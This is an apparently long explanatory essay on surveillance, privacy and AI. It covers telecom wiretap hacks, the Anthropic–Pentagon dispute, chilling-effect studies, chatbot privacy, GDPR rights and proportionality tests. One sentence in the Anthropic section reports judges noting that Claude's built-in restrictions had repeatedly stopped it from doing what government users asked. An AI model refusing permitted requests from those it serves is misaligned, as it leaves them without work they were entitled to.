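In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers, known to security researchers as Salt Typhoon, had reached systems that American companies use to carry out wiretap orders. In November, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency confirmed that hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.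 A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

In December 2024 the White House counted nine affected American telecommunications companies. In August 2025 the FBI said the wider campaign had hit at least 200 American organizations and reached 80 countries.

Not all of this harm came from the wiretap law. Telephone companies would have kept call records for billing anyway, and officials have not said publicly how much of the eavesdropping used the wiretap systems. The evidence from Greece is clearer. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on the interception software in Vodafone's network and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

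A court order restrains the police, but it doesn't stop a hacker who can operate the same equipment. Technical defences help more. In December 2024, American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging, even though the FBI had complained for years that such encryption obstructed its investigations. It hides the content of messages even from the company that carries them. In January 2025, the federal communications regulator ruled that the 1994 law required companies to secure their networks against intruders, but it withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership.

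### Cheap analysis and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI can increase monitoring without anyone collecting more data, because it makes existing data much cheaper to analyse. US agencies buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers, which gather them from phone apps and other sources. Just Security reports that several branches of the military have bought access to a database that gains over 100 billion records of internet traffic a day. The Supreme Court requires a warrant when the government makes a phone company hand over location records, but agencies maintain that this rule doesn't apply to data they buy. The purchases cover far more than the telephone records that the National Security Agency collected in bulk until Congress ended the programme.

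As Bostrom pointed out, governments used to lack the staff to go through large amounts of information. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to watch protesters and civil rights groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, notes that one per cent of East Germany's population served as informants, in addition to the secret police's full-time staff. AI agents could do much of this work, and they would not leak secrets or disobey an illegal order. At a hypothetical price of one dollar each, software profiles of all 340 million or so Americans would cost about $340 million, a tiny fraction of the US defence budget.

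Agencies already had software that linked databases through shared details such as a telephone number. According to Just Security, language models can also read unsorted reports and posts, infer a person's political views, and sometimes identify an anonymous writer from the text alone. They make mistakes, and an analyst who trusts a wrong answer could put an innocent person on a watchlist.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) was partly about this kind of analysis. Defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).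 Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can legally buy records that reveal little individually, and that AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He argued that this kind of mass domestic surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

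The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance but wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes. The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, considered a further restriction unnecessary because law and policy already barred such surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, objected to giving a supplier a veto over the military. His objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

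Anthropic and the Pentagon could both oppose mass domestic surveillance because they defined it differently. According to Just Security, the Pentagon does not count its purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. The talks broke down over this kind of data, according to New York Times and Atlantic reports summarized in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material gathered under foreign intelligence law. In return, it wanted a binding promise that the government would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans, and the Pentagon refused.

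On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts under different statutes and got opposite results.

On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it and had no good reason to expect sabotage. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once the military had it. Its ban on mass surveillance was only a contract term, which it had no technical means of enforcing.

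On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic under a 2018 law on supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

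The rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier and do not settle whether it may use AI to analyse data it has bought about the whole population. A digital rights advocate criticises the California ruling for this in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, and wants Congress to decide. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying some kinds of data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up.

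For now, the limits depend largely on each company's contract. Eight other companies, including OpenAI, agreed in May to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on the Pentagon's classified networks. An OpenAI employee writes that the company's contract rules out domestic mass surveillance, including by analyzing commercial data. Senator Ron Wyden asked Anthropic and three rivals in a letter whether they prohibit such analysis, according to The Spokesman-Review.

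The dispute shows that the Pentagon insisted on keeping the option of analysing purchased data, and that it turned to other suppliers when one refused. It is weaker evidence of growth than the other cases because it does not show that the Pentagon has used AI to profile the population.

### The airport scanners that came to show less

On Christmas Day 2009 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security checks at American airports, responded by quickly installing many more scanners that could see through clothing. An officer in a separate room examined an image of each passenger's body. The TSA said its airport machines could not store these images, but in 2010 it emerged that US marshals had saved about 35,000 images from a scanner at a Florida courthouse.

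Software now examines the scan, and nobody sees an image of the passenger's body. The officer and the passenger see the same generic outline of a person, with a box marking any place that needs a closer look.

Complaints from passengers and a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, helped bring about this change. In July 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that the TSA should have asked for public comment before making the scanners a routine check. But the court let the scanning continue and rejected the claim that the scans were unconstitutional searches. Five days later the TSA announced that it would install the outline software on one type of scanner. The ruling can't have been the only reason, because the agency had been testing the software since February.

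In February 2012, Congress then passed a law requiring every scanner to use such software by June, with a possible one-year extension. Rapiscan, which made the X-ray scanners, could not produce the software in time. The TSA ended Rapiscan's contract and removed about 250 machines.

The new design also suited the TSA, which no longer needed an officer in a separate room. Members of Congress could vote for privacy without weakening the search for bombs, so they risked little blame if an attack followed. They might have hesitated if protecting privacy had meant removing the scanners.

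The scanner's software can mistake a fold in clothing for a threat, and the passenger then gets a pat-down. Passengers had regained some privacy, but they lost some of their ability to refuse the scanner in December 2015. Until then they could choose a pat-down instead, but the TSA announced that it could make the scanner compulsory for some of them.

### When monitoring grows

The scanners best fit the argument about missed attacks, since one failed bombing led to their rapid spread, but they are also the case in which Congress forced a retreat. No missed attack started the growth in the other four cases. Singapore's police used a power they already had, inflation lowered the real value of the cash threshold, hackers broke into telephone networks, and AI made purchased data more useful.

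In those cases, the data or equipment already existed and could be put to a new use without a public vote. This suggests that monitoring grows most easily when nobody has to propose the expansion openly. The argument about blame may explain why officials rarely give up a power, but it explains less about how they acquire one.

Clear statutory limits helped in Singapore and at American airports. The airport rule worked particularly well because engineers had found a less revealing way to do the same job. An agency that wants to know about people's private lives has no such substitute, because a less revealing method would give it less of the information it wants.

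These cases can't show how often monitoring grows, because they are well known only because something went wrong or changed. A database that kept to its original purpose for 30 years would rarely make the news. Anyone who predicts that a particular AI safety measure will grow therefore has to explain how that would happen, as Volokh did with gun registration.

The prospect of expansion can also block a good measure, because people who would support a modest rule by itself vote against it for fear of what others will do next. Volokh calls this the "slippery slope inefficiency" and suggests that firm limits on government power can make such rules easier to accept. Someone who favours a register of AI chips but distrusts the police might support it if the law barred all other uses from the start, as Australia's contact-tracing law did. A legal bar would not stop an intruder from copying the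 register, so legislators would also have to limit what it contains.

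## What people lose when they cannot be alone or say no

People behave differently when they think somebody may be watching, so even a monitoring system that never leaks data and is only used for its original purpose can affect them. Scholars call this a chilling effect when it deters people from doing something lawful. It is hard to measure because researchers have to detect what people didn't do, such as searches they avoided making or messages they decided not to write. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) and called fears of this kind "too speculative", as Penney recounts in *Chilling Effects* (2016).

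### Reading and searching after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents copied by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described PRISM, a programme that collected data from large internet companies. Penney wanted to know whether people then stopped reading about subjects that might make them look suspicious. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched a government list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

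Average monthly views fell by about 19 per cent after the disclosures. To separate a sudden drop from a gradual trend, Penney fitted one line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. He left out the article on Hamas because its 1.2 million views in July 2014, during a war in Gaza, had distorted the totals. Views of the other 47 articles dropped immediately by just under 25 per cent. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures, and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

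However, overall traffic to English Wikipedia also dropped that June, so Penney compared the 30 terrorism articles most likely to worry readers with articles on less sensitive subjects. For two groups, he also corrected for the fact that each month's traffic tends to resemble the previous month's.

| Articles | Immediate drop | Drop after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | about 26% | about 25% |
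| 23 on domestic security | about 19% | about 7% |
| 34 on infrastructure | about 2% | – |
| All of English Wikipedia | about 15% | – |

Penney calls the 19 per cent drop statistically insignificant in his text, but his table gives it a p-value of 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard. The drop becomes insignificant only after the correction. Surveillance might explain between 7 and 24 percentage points of the drop, depending on the comparison.

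Some of the longer decline may have come from readers switching to phones. *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper The Signpost, notes that combined desktop and mobile figures go back only to 2015. Penney's counts for individual articles came from an older service that left out mobile readers, while his total for all of Wikipedia included them. He also could not tell whether people read about the same subjects elsewhere.

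Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar drop in Google searches. According to an abstract on The Living Library, they had people rate 282 search terms for sensitivity and compared search volumes in 11 countries before and after the disclosures. In one version of the paper, searches for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by about 10 per cent. Penney cites a 5 per cent fall from another version.

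Priceonomics reports that people abroad also made fewer searches for personally sensitive terms such as "escorts", but Americans did not. Fear of the US government alone would not easily explain this difference, since it has more power over Americans. Some people may also have used another search engine instead of censoring themselves. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rosso and colleagues, who found a strong rise in searches on DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, beginning in the same month.

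### Experiments, surveys and monitoring at work

Festic and colleagues also ran an experiment with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. They contacted each person 19 times over six weeks and randomly exposed them to accounts of how companies and governments automatically collect data about people. After seeing one, participants felt less comfortable than usual about searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details online. But those who saw more accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable than those who saw fewer, which suggests that people react to a reminder and then recover. The experiment measured how comfortable people felt, which may differ from what they do.

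Some studies have found little or no chilling effect. One by Maaß and colleagues, cited by Festic and colleagues, examined over 7 million Facebook comments from before and after a German law against online hate speech came into force. The share of deleted comments rose slightly, but the study found no other sign of self-censorship. In a survey of Muslim Americans reported in Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, 77.2 per cent said they knew no other Muslims who had changed their behaviour online to avoid scrutiny. But people who fear surveillance may not admit it to a telephone interviewer.

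Employees usually know that their employer is monitoring them, and the employer can punish them. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), a meta-analysis, found that monitored workers were slightly less satisfied (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11). They performed no better (−0.01) and were slightly more likely to do things that harm the employer (0.09). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in stress between workers. These results may be a poor guide to monitoring at home, because people expect supervision at work and can leave it behind in the evening.

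The measured effects are mostly small, but an average can hide large effects on a few people. Traffic would fall by 5 per cent if one reader in 20 stopped reading about a subject altogether, or if every reader read 5 per cent less. The difference matters when judging the harm, because the person who stops may be a journalist or someone with a relative in an extremist group.

### What people withhold from chatbots

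Chatbot users hold back when they expect someone they know to read the conversation. For *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), Song, Lee and colleagues surveyed 245 people in Korea about sharing a chatbot subscription and interviewed 36. Users adjusted their behaviour because the people sharing the account could see their chats. The researchers recruited many participants through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common this is.

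People seem much less cautious about the company that runs the chatbot. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). Although 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, nearly half had discussed their health and over a third their finances. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported telling a chatbot more when it seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, found that people often reveal too much when a chatbot interviews them about a sensitive topic.

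The exceptions involve a specific danger. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, half of them in states that ban abortion. Most were willing to share this information in return for useful answers, but they were more worried about asking about abortion because the conversations might be used to prosecute them. A participant in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) now asks only generic questions, without logging in.

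Kaleva and colleagues found that participants were often unsure or wrong about what happens to their data, so we shouldn't conclude that most people don't mind monitoring. None of these studies compares people who know that an AI company may report them to the police with people who don't, so they can't show how much police referrals deter people. If referrals become better known, users may become more careful.

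### Why solitude matters even if nothing leaks

Even if no hacker ever steals a recording and no official ever misuses one, a person who knows that somebody could listen may leave something unsaid. Keeping the recordings secure afterwards can't undo that.

People need to try out thoughts they may later reject. A student might argue for a repugnant view to find out what is wrong with it. Song and colleagues point out that chatbot conversations contain "cognitive traces", which show how a person reasons and feels as well as what they conclude. Someone reading a record of the student's conversation could mistake her argument for her beliefs. Penney cites the legal scholar Neil Richards, who calls the freedom to read, think and communicate privately "intellectual privacy" and considers it necessary for self-government.

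People also need somewhere to confide distress. Many new mothers are horrified by unwanted thoughts of harming their babies, which they very rarely act on. A mother who describes such a thought may learn that it is common and that she can get help. Software that scans for threats could flag the same words as a plan. If she fears that a stranger will read them and call the police, she may tell nobody. Some people already prefer to confide in a machine. In written answers collected for Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), one person describes telling AI about "the ills I have done" because other people might be judgmental.

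Dissent often begins in private. A civil servant who suspects her minister of breaking the law may draft a complaint, show it to her husband, and put it away for a month. She may decide she was wrong. If her employer could see the first draft, she would have to risk her job before she knew whether she had anything to complain about.

An essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026), applies this reasoning to whole societies. Schneier expects AI to combine cameras, digital tracking and databases so that governments can enforce almost any rule immediately. He argues that same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana went from immoral and illegal, to moral but illegal, and finally to moral and legal. This required some people to break the old rules and show others that the result was acceptable. He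 argues that social progress would become impossible if AI surveillance stopped such experiments.

Schneier's word "impossible" is too strong. The FBI watched American gay rights groups in the 1950s, and the movement grew anyway. People can also campaign against a law without breaking it. Schneier could answer that informants and paper files missed most of what people did, so the past is a poor guide to a system that misses very little. His argument is most convincing where a law forbids the conduct that might change people's minds. Gay couples helped change attitudes by being open with relatives and colleagues, but many had first lived together in secret and could choose when to tell people.

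### "I have nothing to hide"

Many people argue that monitoring harms only the guilty. This may be nearly true for someone with a secure job and conventional opinions. A program scans her recipes and holiday plans, but no reviewer ever sees them, and her life goes on as before.

People can't know which of their activities will stay lawful. Until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, the US Constitution protected a woman's right to an abortion. Some states then banned abortion, and messages about ending a pregnancy could be used as evidence of a crime.

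She may also have good reasons to keep lawful things to herself. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey uses AI to plan what to say to people and does not usually tell them about being autistic. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2007 that the "nothing to hide" reply wrongly assumes privacy is about hiding misconduct. An innocent person can also be suspected by mistake, as in the earlier example of a very accurate detector.

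Even if she is right about herself, she can't waive other people's privacy. A woman hiding from a violent husband has a lawful secret, and she could be killed if it got out.

### Whether a machine can watch

Another reply is that software doesn't observe anyone. The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that a computer sifting messages does not invade privacy, because it isn't sentient, and that it even keeps intelligence officers from reading most messages. Some evidence suggests that people do feel differently about machines. In DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* (2026), 32 per cent of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo sells privacy, so it has an interest in such results.

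Posner's argument holds for software that can't tell anyone what it finds. A spam filter that moves a message to another folder leaves the user as alone as before. But a chatbot company's scanner can alert a reviewer, and the user can't tell when it will. The woman in Florida who allegedly used Claude like a diary later faced a criminal charge. People may also be open with chatbots because they misunderstand the terms. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, writes that the interface "invites intimacy" while fine print that most users will never read reserves broad rights.

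### What it costs to say no

A rule can allow people to refuse monitoring but make them give up so much that few can do so. Google, for example, lets people stop it from reusing their chatbot conversations more broadly. But according to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, that setting also generally keeps chats from being saved, so users can't easily return to an unfinished conversation.

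Face scans at US airport security checkpoints compare a passenger's face with the photo on their identity document. The TSA says that passengers may ask an officer to check the document instead and will not lose their place in line. But to refuse the scan, a passenger has to know this and be willing to question an officer while other people wait in line. In 2023 Senator Jeff Merkley told The Washington Post that when he declined the scan at a Washington airport, an officer warned him of a significant delay. There was none, but a passenger about to miss a flight might have given in.

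At the US border, the ability to refuse a photograph depends on citizenship. Americans can ask for a manual passport check instead, but under a rule that took effect in December 2025, the government can require nearly all foreigners to be photographed when they enter or leave the country, so they can refuse only by not travelling there.

American drivers could find it much harder to refuse monitoring by their cars. Under a 2021 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) must require new cars to have technology that passively detects impaired drivers, without making them blow into a tube, and prevents or limits their driving. The EU already requires drowsiness warnings in new cars, but these don't stop anyone from driving.

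No new car has to have the American system yet. NHTSA asked for public comment around the start of 2024 but missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule. Once it issues a rule, carmakers would have two to three years to comply. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off funding for the requirement.

The safety case is strong. Drunk-driving crashes killed about 12,400 people in the United States in 2023, and roughly four in ten people killed in such crashes are not the drunk driver. But Americans make roughly 600 million car trips a day. If the system wrongly stopped a sober driver on one trip in 1,000, it would block 600,000 trips a day, some of them to hospital.

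The law doesn't require the car to report anyone to the police, so a well-designed system could preserve the driver's privacy. People could refuse the system for years by driving older cars, but eventually they would have to stop driving to avoid it, and people in places with no buses couldn't do that.

Two Swiss cantons have tried to protect refusal in their constitutions. In June 2023, 94 per cent of voters in Geneva approved a right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to a life offline. More than 91 per cent of voters in Neuchâtel approved a similar right in November 2024. A Geneva resident who can't or won't use the internet can now cite the constitution when asking a cantonal office to accept a paper form.

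These rights mainly bind public authorities, while federal law governs how private companies use data. They also don't specify which services must remain available offline, so their practical effect depends on later laws and court rulings. A bank could still close its last branch, and an employer could still require job applicants to use an app.

### What European data protection law lets people refuse

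Article 21 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to refuse that bears on monitoring. A person can object to the use of their data, for reasons connected with their particular situation, when an organization justifies that use by a public task or its own "legitimate interests". The organization must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests or it needs the data for legal claims. The right to object is absolute only for direct marketing. It doesn't apply if the organization needs the data to fulfil a contract or obey a law.

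Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to use the contract exception.

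Neither Article 21 nor Article 22 gives a chatbot user a dependable way to refuse safety scanning. A company that relies on its legitimate interests to justify scanning would have to consider an objection under Article 21, but it could reply that preventing murder is a compelling ground for continuing. If a law required the scanning, the user could not object under Article 21. Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, so it doesn't cover the scanning itself or a police referral that a trained employee has properly reviewed. It might help someone whose account a program had closed without human involvement, if losing the account affected them seriously enough.

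### The case against a right to refuse

One person's refusal can endanger others. An unvaccinated child can infect a baby who is too young for the vaccine, and a drunk driver can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. This is why courts have accepted penalties for refusal. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine for a man who refused a smallpox vaccination. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Czech rules that fined parents and kept unvaccinated children out of nursery schools.

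These penalties still left people some room to refuse. The American defendant could pay his fine, and Czech law did not allow doctors to vaccinate a child by force. Courts have also considered how intrusive a measure is. In 2016 the US Supreme Court held that states may make it a crime for an arrested driver to refuse a breath test, but not to refuse a blood test when police have no warrant. Both tests follow an arrest, whereas technology in every new car would check drivers nobody suspects.

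Vaccination can also work without everybody. If each infected person would infect *R* others in a population without immunity, an outbreak shrinks once the immune share exceeds

1 − 1/*R*.

For measles, *R* is around 15, so about 93 per cent of people need to be immune. The remaining 7 per cent can include some who refuse, as long as they don't all live in the same place.

A system meant to catch rare plotters doesn't have this margin. If 7 per cent of the world's 8 billion people could opt out, 560 million would go unmonitored, and the 8,000 plotters in the earlier example would have a strong reason to be among them. The authorities could treat refusal as grounds for suspicion, but then innocent people would become suspects for saying no. If only universal monitoring could stop a weapon like Bostrom's "easy nukes", a real right to refuse would defeat the purpose of the monitoring. People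 who want to keep that right therefore have to oppose such a system altogether rather than accept an opt-out.

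## How a proportionality test judges safety monitoring

Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places treat privacy as a right that a government may restrict if it can justify doing so. They usually judge the justification with a proportionality test, which Law and Other Things' *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review* calls the leading framework for evaluating rights violations worldwide. A court asks four questions in order:

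1. *Legitimate aim*: is the measure meant to achieve something important enough to restrict a right, such as preventing murder?
2. *Suitability*: does it help to achieve that aim?
3. *Necessity*: would a less intrusive measure achieve the aim as well?
4. *Balance*: does the measure gain enough to justify what people lose?

The measure has to pass all four steps, so a government can't make up for failing on necessity by pointing to a very important aim. Safety monitoring rarely fails the first two, because preventing mass murder is a legitimate aim and courts usually ask only whether a measure contributes something to its aim. Most of the argument is about necessity and balance.

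### DNA from people nobody had convicted

In January 2001 English police arrested an 11-year-old boy, known in court as S., for attempted robbery and took his fingerprints and DNA. A court acquitted him five months later. In March 2001 they arrested Michael Marper for harassing his partner, and prosecutors dropped the case after the couple reconciled. S. and Marper both asked the police to destroy their records. The police refused because a new law allowed them to keep the records indefinitely.

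The British courts sided with the police. Lord Steyn, who gave the leading judgment in the House of Lords, doubted that storing the records interfered with private life at all. He also noted that almost 6,000 DNA profiles the police would have had to destroy under the old law had matched traces from crime scenes, including those of 53 murders and 94 rapes.

In *Case of S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed. It held that storing the records was itself an interference, whether or not anyone used them later. The court accepted that the government had a legitimate aim and that the larger database had helped to detect crime. But the figures did not show how many matches had led to convictions. In most of the cases the government described, the suspect's DNA had matched a trace from an earlier crime. The police could have found such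 a match by checking the database once after the arrest, without keeping the suspect's profile indefinitely.

The European Court of Human Rights also objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the power. The police could keep records whatever the person's age or the seriousness of the offence, with no time limit and no independent review. Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted people only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and only for three years, which a judge could extend by two. The government replied that the comparison meant little because Britain was ahead of other countries in using DNA. The judges answered that a state claiming to be a pioneer "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". The same answer would apply to the first government to monitor its population with AI.

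Parliament changed the law in 2012. By the following autumn the government had deleted 1,766,000 DNA profiles and 1,672,000 fingerprint records taken from innocent adults and from children, Brokenshire (2013) told the House of Commons in *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report*. It had also destroyed all 7,753,000 physical samples, according to the UK government's *NDNAD Annual Report 2012-13*. A measure that was permanent in law was therefore reversed, although the deletions came almost five years after the judgment. The database survived, and *Was this an ending* argues that stricter erasure helped secure its future.

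In 2020 the court applied similar reasoning to a man convicted of drink driving. It found that the United Kingdom had breached his privacy by keeping his DNA, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely, as EDRi's *ECtHR* notes.

### Phone records of a whole population

S. and Marper had been suspects, but a directive the EU adopted in 2006 covered everyone. It required telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for between six months and two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. The Court of Justice of the European Union, a separate court that interprets EU law, declared the directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

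The directive passed the first two steps because fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and the records could help investigators. Criminals could use services that the directive did not cover, but the judges thought this made retention less effective rather than unsuitable. Similarly, a European court would probably not find chatbot scanning unsuitable just because a careful attacker can run a model at home.

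The directive failed on necessity. It covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to serious crime, and did not limit retention to a particular period, place or group. It also did not require a court or independent body to approve access to the records. In an opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021), an Advocate General, who advises the judges, began his list of the most important retention rulings with this one.

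Some governments kept retention laws of their own, and the question returned in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case named after a French digital rights group. The Court of Justice of the European Union again rejected general retention as a routine precaution, but this time it described an exception. A government may order companies to keep everybody's traffic and location data if:

- the country faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable";
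- a court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, can check that the threat exists and that the safeguards are in place;
- the order lasts only as long as is strictly necessary, though the government may extend it if the threat persists.

For serious crime that does not threaten national security, the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed only targeted retention of communications records, limited by objective criteria such as particular people or places. eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, explains that the judges took general retention so seriously because there is no link between what the people in the records have done and what the law is trying to achieve. The judges set similar conditions for software that analyses everyone's communications records for signs of terrorism. They also required a person to check each positive result before the authorities acted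 against anyone.

The court repeated the national security exception in *Press Release No 156/22* (2022), which announced a ruling on German law. But national courts have read the exception differently. Rojszczak's *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data* criticizes the position of France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, which accepted in 2021 that the terrorist threat to France justified general retention. If a long-running threat can justify retention, the exception can remain in force for years.

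In April 2024, in a case about online copyright, the Court of Justice allowed general retention of internet addresses even for investigating ordinary offences. It did so only because companies had to store the addresses separately from other data, so that nobody could combine the two to draw precise conclusions about a person's private life.

A German case shows why judges ask for evidence of a specific threat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police in North Rhine-Westphalia collected records on about 5.2 million people and searched them for young Muslim men who might be terrorists in hiding. The screening was not known to have exposed any hidden terrorists. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the general danger of terrorism since the attacks did not justify the screening, and that the police needed facts pointing to a concrete danger.

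### Alexy's weight formula

Judges often describe balancing as if they were weighing objects, without explaining how heavy anything is. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), the German legal theorist Robert Alexy tried to set out the reasoning as a formula:

weight of privacy = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂).

The top line concerns the right that the measure restricts, here privacy, and the bottom line concerns the aim, here safety. Each has three scores:

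- *I* is the seriousness of the loss. For privacy, this is the loss the measure causes. For safety, it is the loss people would suffer without the measure. A light loss scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4.
- *W* is the importance of the right or aim in general, apart from the case, on the same scale. Alexy gives the right to life more weight than a general freedom to act.
- *R* is the reliability of the factual claims. A reliable claim scores 1, a plausible one ½, and one that is merely not evidently false ¼.

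If the result is above 1, privacy prevails and the measure fails, while a result below 1 means the measure passes. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which Alexy treats as a matter of discretion.

Suppose a government proposes universal monitoring to prevent a catastrophe. The loss of life without protection and the loss of privacy under monitoring would both be serious (4). Life has the highest general importance (4), while privacy has moderate importance (2). The loss of privacy is certain (1) because the measure consists of monitoring people. The result then depends on how strong the evidence is that the monitoring is needed to prevent the catastrophe.

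| Evidence for the safety claim | Safety | Privacy | Weight of privacy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false | 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 2 | The measure fails |
| Plausible | 4 × 4 × ½ = 8 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 1 | Stalemate |
| Reliable | 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | ½ | The measure passes |

The catastrophe is equally severe in every row. Alexy calls the principle behind this the epistemic law of balancing: the more seriously a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its factual basis must be. That basis includes both the danger and the measure's effect on it.

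The formula can also reveal a court's unstated assumption. In 1994 the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis, although it called the legislature's factual claims only "maintainable", which Alexy scores as ½. If the two sides have equal general importance, the harm to public health can score at most 4 × ½ = 2. The loss of liberty is certain, so the ban could pass only if that loss also scored no more than 2. The judges must therefore have considered the threat of criminal punishment for using cannabis a moderate interference at most, which many users would dispute.

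But the numbers are only labels for judgments, as Alexy says. "Light", "moderate" and "serious" rank losses but don't measure the distance between them. His three-step scale also gives every serious loss a 4, whether a bomb kills a hundred people or a germ kills a billion. He offers a finer scale with nine steps that double from 1 to 256. If *I* uses this scale and the other scores stay the same, a catastrophe scores 256 × 4 × ¼ = 256 even on the weakest evidence. Universal monitoring would score 512 and fail if it counted as a very serious interference (256). The result would be a stalemate if the interference were rated one step lower (128), and the monitoring would pass at 64. All three ratings count as serious, and a judge could defend any of them.

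### What no aim may take away

A critic can point to the last row of the table and object that if privacy is only a weight on a scale, a large enough danger will always outweigh it. The Greek constitutional scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis attacked this way of thinking in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?*, calling the test a "misguided quest for precision and objectivity". According to *Human Rights in Times of Illiberal Democracies*, he argued in part that judges have no common unit for comparing a right with a public interest, so their own preferences decide. He later wrote of the test in *Total Freedom* that "we are better off without it".

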